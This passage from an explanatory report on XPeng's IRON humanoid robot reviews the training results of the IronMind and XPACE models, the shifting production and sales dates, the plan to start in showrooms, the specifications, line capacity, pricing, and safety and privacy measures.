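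Most of the gain again comes from pouring. Wei and colleagues reused the earlier banana and pouring trials for the "before" column, and they point out that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the recovery clips from that of additional training. Separating them would require giving another copy of the model the same amount of extra training without the clips. The 86.7% also isn't comparable to the earlier 68.3%, because the tasks are different.

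### Why IronMind describes the hand from the camera

IronMind, the VLA model in the second paper, relies even more on human video. Pan and colleagues first trained it on more than 10,000 hours of material, mostly first-person human video, with some recordings from other kinds of robot. They added data from IRON only afterwards, using about 40,000 teleoperated recordings.

Engineers usually define the position of a robot's hand relative to its torso, but video from a head-mounted camera doesn't show the wearer's torso. If the camera tilts down towards a banana, the wearer may have nodded or bent at the waist, and the hand's position relative to the torso is different in each case. To convert the video into torso-based movements, engineers have to guess the wearer's posture, for example by assuming a straight, upright spine, and wrong guesses introduce errors into the training data.

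Pan and colleagues avoid the guess by describing the hand's position relative to the camera. A person's hand and a robot's hand can then both be, say, 30 centimetres in front of the lens and 10 to the right, regardless of the body's posture. Engineers can calculate the robot's hand position from its joint measurements and the known placement of its camera. The method also makes the robot less sensitive to a slightly misaligned head camera, because the image and the movement share the same reference point.

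The tests on IRON used six out-of-distribution tasks, which involved objects, ways of grasping or instructions that were not in the IRON training recordings. Examples included putting grapes in the left or right basket as told and picking up a kettle by its handle. Each model had 10 trials per task, on a different IRON from the one used to make the recordings.

| Model | Successes in 60 trials | Rate |
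|---|---|---|
| IronMind without pretraining | 3 | 5.0% |
| Best result with up to 5,000 hours | 7 | 11.7% |
| 10,000 hours, relative to the camera | 33 | 55.0% |
| 10,000 hours, relative to the torso | 16 | 26.7% |
| Camera version with added world-prediction training | 19 | 31.7% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 18 | 30.0% |

The camera-based version did about twice as well as the torso-based one with the same data, which is good evidence for the idea. The comparison with InternVLA-A1.5, a model from outside XPeng, is less fair because Pan and colleagues had to reset the part of that model that represents actions, while IronMind kept what it had already learned.

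The jump in success between 5,000 and 10,000 hours of data is harder to interpret. The robot went from succeeding in at most 7 of 60 trials to 33, even though IronMind's prediction error fell smoothly as the data grew. Gradual improvement can produce a jump like this, because a task counts as a success only if every step works. But the 10,000-hour model may also have turned out unusually well. Training several models on each amount of data would settle the question. Until someone does that, it would be rash to assume that another 10,000 hours will bring a similar gain.

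During pretraining, Pan and colleagues also had the network predict the depth of the scene, the kinds of objects in it and how it would look a moment later. This helped in tests on recorded scenes, where the hand's predicted path came within 22.6 centimetres of the target on average, instead of 27.6. But on the real robot, the success rate fell from 55.0% to 31.7%. Pan and colleagues suggest that these predictions may not match what a robot needs when it touches and moves things.

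This weakens one finding of the XPACE paper but doesn't refute XPACE itself, which predicts images in a different way and did well on the robot. Wei and colleagues argue for keeping human demonstrations in the mixture until the end because this reduced errors in predicting recorded movements by 14.0%, compared with 8.5% when they dropped the human data earlier. They did not compare the two recipes on the robot, and IronMind's result is a reason to do so before relying on the difference.

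## Plans for production, factory work and showrooms

In November 2024, XPeng said that IRON was already helping to build its P7+ car. Two years later, the robot's first scheduled job is as a trainee sales assistant in a car showroom, starting in early 2027.

### The P7+ claim

At the debut, XPeng did not publish how many robots took part in building cars, for how long or on how many cars. "Helping to build" a car could therefore mean one robot fitting screws for an afternoon or a crew of robots working every shift. The evidence is XPeng's own factory video and the two jobs that Hilotin listed.

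Later accounts suggest that IRON's work on the P7+ was modest, most likely a trial or a way to record training data. In November 2025 XPeng was still preparing IRON for industrial trials, according to Robotics and Automation News, and Newsgd's *XPeng's AI humanoid robot aiming for mass production in 2026* reported that the robot had "entered factory training". Trials and training normally come before useful work. The redesigned robot may have had to start again, which would explain why they came after the work on the P7+, but in September 2026 XPeng announced that IRON's "first commercial deployments" were still to come, in its sales centres and on its premises.

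### How the production date moved

XPENG promised mass production of IRON in 2026 in its September 2025 release, *LEADING THE FUTURE OF AI MOBILITY*. At AI Day two months later, He Xiaopeng narrowed this to the end of 2026, according to Monika's *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON*. China Daily reported the same goal in January.

He Xiaopeng took direct charge of the robot unit on 10 June 2026 to speed up production, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng takes direct charge as XPENG robot accelerates toward mass production* (2026). In August the unit raised over $900 million in a round initiated by IDG Capital, Gaorong Ventures, Tencent and Alibaba. XPENG's *More than $900 million raised* (2026) puts the unit's value at more than $6.3 billion.

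XPeng opened its production line on 8 September, and an IRON walked off it after automated final assembly. XPeng says it has automated more than 80% of the line's core processes. That would be unusual, because humanoid makers have mostly built small batches with a lot of manual work, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

XPeng kept its year-end target until the earnings call on 16 November, when He Xiaopeng moved it to 1 January 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026). He confirmed the January date at AI Day on 25 November.

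He now speaks of "hardware mass production", which matters more than the one-day delay from the end of the year. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026), XPeng will add new abilities through software updates after production starts, so it can meet the January date with finished hardware even if the robot's skills are incomplete. XPeng also hasn't said how many robots it will build, so even a small first batch would count as meeting the target.

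### When customers will be able to buy one

Reports agree that production is planned for January but differ on when sales will begin. 王 (2026), in *2026小鹏科技日启幕*, wrote that XPeng would officially release IRON in February 2027. According to 凤凰网's *小鹏人形机器人定价超30万元* (2026), the robot will go on sale and reach the public in the second quarter. Brian Gu expects outside sales in the second half of the year, according to 孙 (2026), in *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元*.

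The timetable XPeng published at the Guangzhou Auto Show on 27 November explains most of the disagreement. 爱范儿's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026) reports that XPeng aims to launch IRON to business customers in the second quarter and start selling it globally in the second half. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026) gives the same order. XPeng will publish detailed prices only at the launch, so sales would naturally follow in the second half, as Gu expects. 凤凰网 seems to have treated the launch and the first deliveries as one event. The February date is probably a mistake, since the Chinese for "February" and "second quarter" both begin with "two".

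If Gu is right, deliveries have slipped too. As late as October, XPeng planned to start them in the first half of 2027, and in Europe later that year, according to TechNode's *XPENG plans humanoid robot deliveries in 2027 and European rollout* (2026). New Chinese export controls on legged robots take effect on 29 December 2026, but XPeng's executives say the controls will not affect exports of complete IRON robots.

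Homes are further off. He Xiaopeng expects broader household use around 2029 or later, and says a home robot must first be safe and able to do practical tasks, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). Gu was more optimistic in an interview with CNBC, saying that robots would enter homes within one to two years, as Kitson (2026), in *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027*, reported. Both could be right if a few early buyers take robots home in 2028. But the later date is the safer one to plan on, given how XPeng's earlier forecasts turned out:

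| Step | Earlier forecast | Plan in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots selling goods in shops | By autumn 2024 (made in October 2023) | First quarter of 2027, as trainees |
| Mass production | By the end of 2026 (made in November 2025) | January 2027 |
| First deliveries | First half of 2027 (made in October 2026) | Probably second half of 2027 |
| Robots in homes | By mid-2024, for robots of any kind (made in mid-2022) | Around 2029 or later |

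The forecasts that were delayed by years were about robots doing useful work among people. The planned start date for XPeng's production line has barely changed, and meeting it depends mostly on XPeng itself.

### Why showrooms come before factories

By November 2025, XPeng had decided to start with commercial settings (TechNode, 2025). EVMagz named the steelmaker Baosteel as XPeng's partner for industrial work. In June 2026, 孙 reported on an internal letter in which He Xiaopeng put the company's own stores first.

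In November 2026, he explained that demand for guides is clear and that a showroom is a controlled setting. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he thinks the hard part is building robots that cover their own costs without constant human help. He also thinks that guiding visitors in shops and museums already makes more economic sense than industrial work, which XPeng plans to enter later.

凤凰网 adds that service tasks bring in money sooner because they are more structured and quicker to set up. The point about structure is doubtful, since the same part arrives in the same place every minute or so on a car assembly line, while a showroom visitor can ask anything and a child can run in front of the robot.

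A better explanation is that a guide hardly needs hands. He Xiaopeng admitted at AI Day that IRON's hand skills are at an early stage. In XPeng's own tests, an IRON put a banana in a basket in 18 of 20 attempts, even after extra training. At the same failure rate, a robot fitting one part a minute would miss

60 × 2/20 = 6 parts an hour,

and somebody would have to stand beside it to put them right. A guide mostly has to walk, point and talk. The jobs that XPeng lists next, which are training, livestreaming and hosting events, don't demand much of the fingers either. Even on XPeng's industrial sites, the plan in September was for inspections and carrying small items.

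Mistakes are also less serious in a showroom. If IRON gives the wrong boot size for a car, a salesperson can correct it, whereas a badly fitted part may leave the factory with the car. XPeng owns the robot and controls the trial, so the company can start the trial before finding an outside customer.

凤凰网 expects the early service jobs to provide operating data for later industrial use. That data may help with navigation, battery life and reliability, but explaining cars in a showroom will teach the robot little about assembly tasks such as fitting a door seal.

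XPeng's choice reflects IRON itself more than the market for factory robots. UBTECH, a rival in Shenzhen, started with factories. UBTECH (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had begun delivering several hundred of its industrial Walker S2 humanoids and had orders worth more than 800 million yuan. The company's statement doesn't show how well the robots work, but it suggests that industrial customers will pay for humanoids.

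### The production IRON

The production IRON is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, 8 cm shorter and 8 kg lighter than the 2024 IRON. It has 76 degrees of freedom, six fewer than the 2025 version. The hands account for two of the six and now have 21 degrees of freedom each.

Gasgoo gives enough of the breakdown to reconstruct the rest. The neck has three and the hips and waist have nine. With 42 in the hands, that leaves

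76 − 42 − 3 − 9 = 22

for the arms and the lower legs. Two arms with the usual seven joints would use 14 of these, leaving four for each leg below the hip. One at the knee, two at the ankle and one at the toes would fit exactly. This is a guess, but it shows that 76 is a believable count for a robot of this shape.

iMagazine's *Roboty produkują roboty?* (2026), a critical Polish report, presents the smaller number as a cut behind the publicity. It may be one, but fewer joints also mean fewer parts that can break, and a shop guide will hardly miss one movement in each hand.

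The same report says the production version has a semi-solid battery, which still contains some liquid or gel. XPeng said in November that production robots would have a solid-state pack storing more than 300 watt-hours per kilogram. In 2025 it had promised an "all-solid-state" battery, and dropping the word "all" would be consistent with iMagazine's account. The name of the cell's manufacturer or an independent teardown would show which type it is.

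More than 1,500 touch points cover over 80% of what XPeng calls the key areas, including the hands, arms, hips, legs and feet, but He Xiaopeng named touch as the main unsolved technical problem. Sensors can detect pressure on a finger, and the software then has to work out whether a cup is slipping.

For the showroom job, IRON can speak more than a dozen languages and take a list of tasks by voice or app. XPeng says the robot can map a new place after walking through it once and then find its way around offline. It is splash-proof but can't work outdoors in the rain. "It certainly won't be a perfect employee," He Xiaopeng said. For now he recommends it for stable, repetitive tasks.

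XPeng also advertises round-the-clock availability. IRON can plug itself in standing or sitting, and 20 minutes of charging gives it 1.5 hours of operation. It can therefore work for at most

90 / (90 + 20) ≈ 82% of the time,

or about 19.6 hours a day. A business that wanted nine robots on duty at every moment would need 11. The real share will be lower, because the sum leaves out the walk to the charger, and the running time may assume light work.

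### How many robots the line could build

The line can finish one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity, according to Faisal (2026), in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor*. XPeng's September release on the line doesn't include that figure, so it needs some caution. If it is right, the line could build

60 / 2.5 = 24 robots an hour.

This is capacity, not output. XPeng had eight IRONs at the Guangzhou Auto Show, or 20 minutes' work for such a line.

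Based on this figure, one line running nonstop would build about 210,000 robots a year. *Race against Tesla* (Ren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 He Xiaopeng projected sales of 1 million robots by 2030. Even running nonstop from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2030, one line would build only about 840,000. XPeng would need more lines, and it says it designed the plant for rapid expansion.

Finding buyers would be harder. He Xiaopeng said in November that the world market for advanced robots may be only tens of thousands of units today. A million robots over four years would average 250,000 a year for XPeng alone, several times that market. Xu Xiaolan, who chairs the Chinese Institute of Electronics, is more hopeful and told a robot conference in August that the industry was entering large-scale commercialisation. Xu was speaking from inside the industry and gave no sales estimate.

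Faisal also mentions a first purchase order "tied to the P7" at the auto show. The P7 is a car, and the sentence is too unclear to show that XPeng has found a customer for the robot. Gasgoo expects outside orders to depend on how efficiently and reliably IRON works in XPeng's stores and what it costs to run.

### Price, spending and subscriptions

He Xiaopeng said in early December that IRON will cost more than 300,000 yuan (about $45,000), which is close to the highest starting price among XPeng's cars. He expects a profit margin of around 50%, nearly four times that of the car business, and good profits within a year of starting mass production. He also says that in three to five years, robots could earn XPeng more than cars do.

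XPeng's spending on robot research and development is approaching 3 billion yuan in 2026, and nearly 10,000 people from its car business are supporting the work. A margin of 50% on a 300,000-yuan robot is 150,000 yuan. If that is the margin before research costs, as seems likely, XPeng would have to sell

3,000,000,000 / 150,000 = 20,000 robots

to recover one year of spending. That could be a large part of the present world market, by He Xiaopeng's own estimate. The sum would look better if part of the spending also benefited the cars, which use the same chips and some of the same models.

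XPeng also plans to earn income from its robots after selling them. He Xiaopeng says that one-time hardware sales won't sustain growth, so the company will charge for software subscriptions and for the tokens that the robot's AI models process. Outside developers will be able to sell new abilities through a Skills Store and a Model Store. According to 凤凰网, he expects software to make up as much as half of a robot's cost, compared with 10% of a car's. Continuing to improve that software would cost money long after the robots leave the factory.

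The purchase price is a poor guide to what IRON will cost customers. If a robot lasts three years, the purchase alone would come to at least 100,000 yuan a year, before subscriptions, repairs and the time of any staff who look after it. About 98% of planned production will go to outside businesses, so they are the main customers who must find the robot worth that cost. If XPeng put 100 robots in its own stores and kept to that split, it would have to place another 4,900 with outside businesses.

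### Safety and privacy among the public

A 62 kg robot in a shop can hurt someone by walking into them, trapping their fingers or falling on them. XPeng has announced measures against all three. The 2025 IRON had indoor automatic emergency braking, a term borrowed from cars. For the production version, XPeng adds obstacle avoidance, protection against pinching and burns, and an emergency stop on a remote control, alongside physical buttons and an app.

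Stopping is harder for a walking robot than for a car, because a robot that freezes in mid-step or loses motor power may topple. To stop safely, it usually has to put a foot down first and then keep balancing. XPeng's descriptions of IRON don't include the distance it needs to stop at walking speed or explain what the emergency button does to the motors, though a useful specification would cover both.

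Falls are the best-documented danger, since an IRON fell in a shopping mall in January 2026. XPeng now lists an instability control system, duplicate communication channels and a self-check after a fall. Faisal also describes an independent backup controller that keeps the robot upright if its main computer fails. This backup might not help on a slippery floor or after a push, when the main controller is working but still can't recover. Readers would need a published count of falls per hour of operation to judge whether the new robot is safer.

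In 2025 XPeng announced a "Fourth Law", added to the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which promises that users' private data never leaves the robot. The production IRON runs its main models on board and has a dedicated security key, which makes the promise technically possible.

But XPeng also wants IRON to recognise and remember the people it meets, and it expects robots at work to supply data that improves its models. Unless all that learning happens inside each robot, some data has to leave the robot. XPeng would need to say which recordings it counts as private, and whether "users" includes showroom visitors who have not agreed to any terms.
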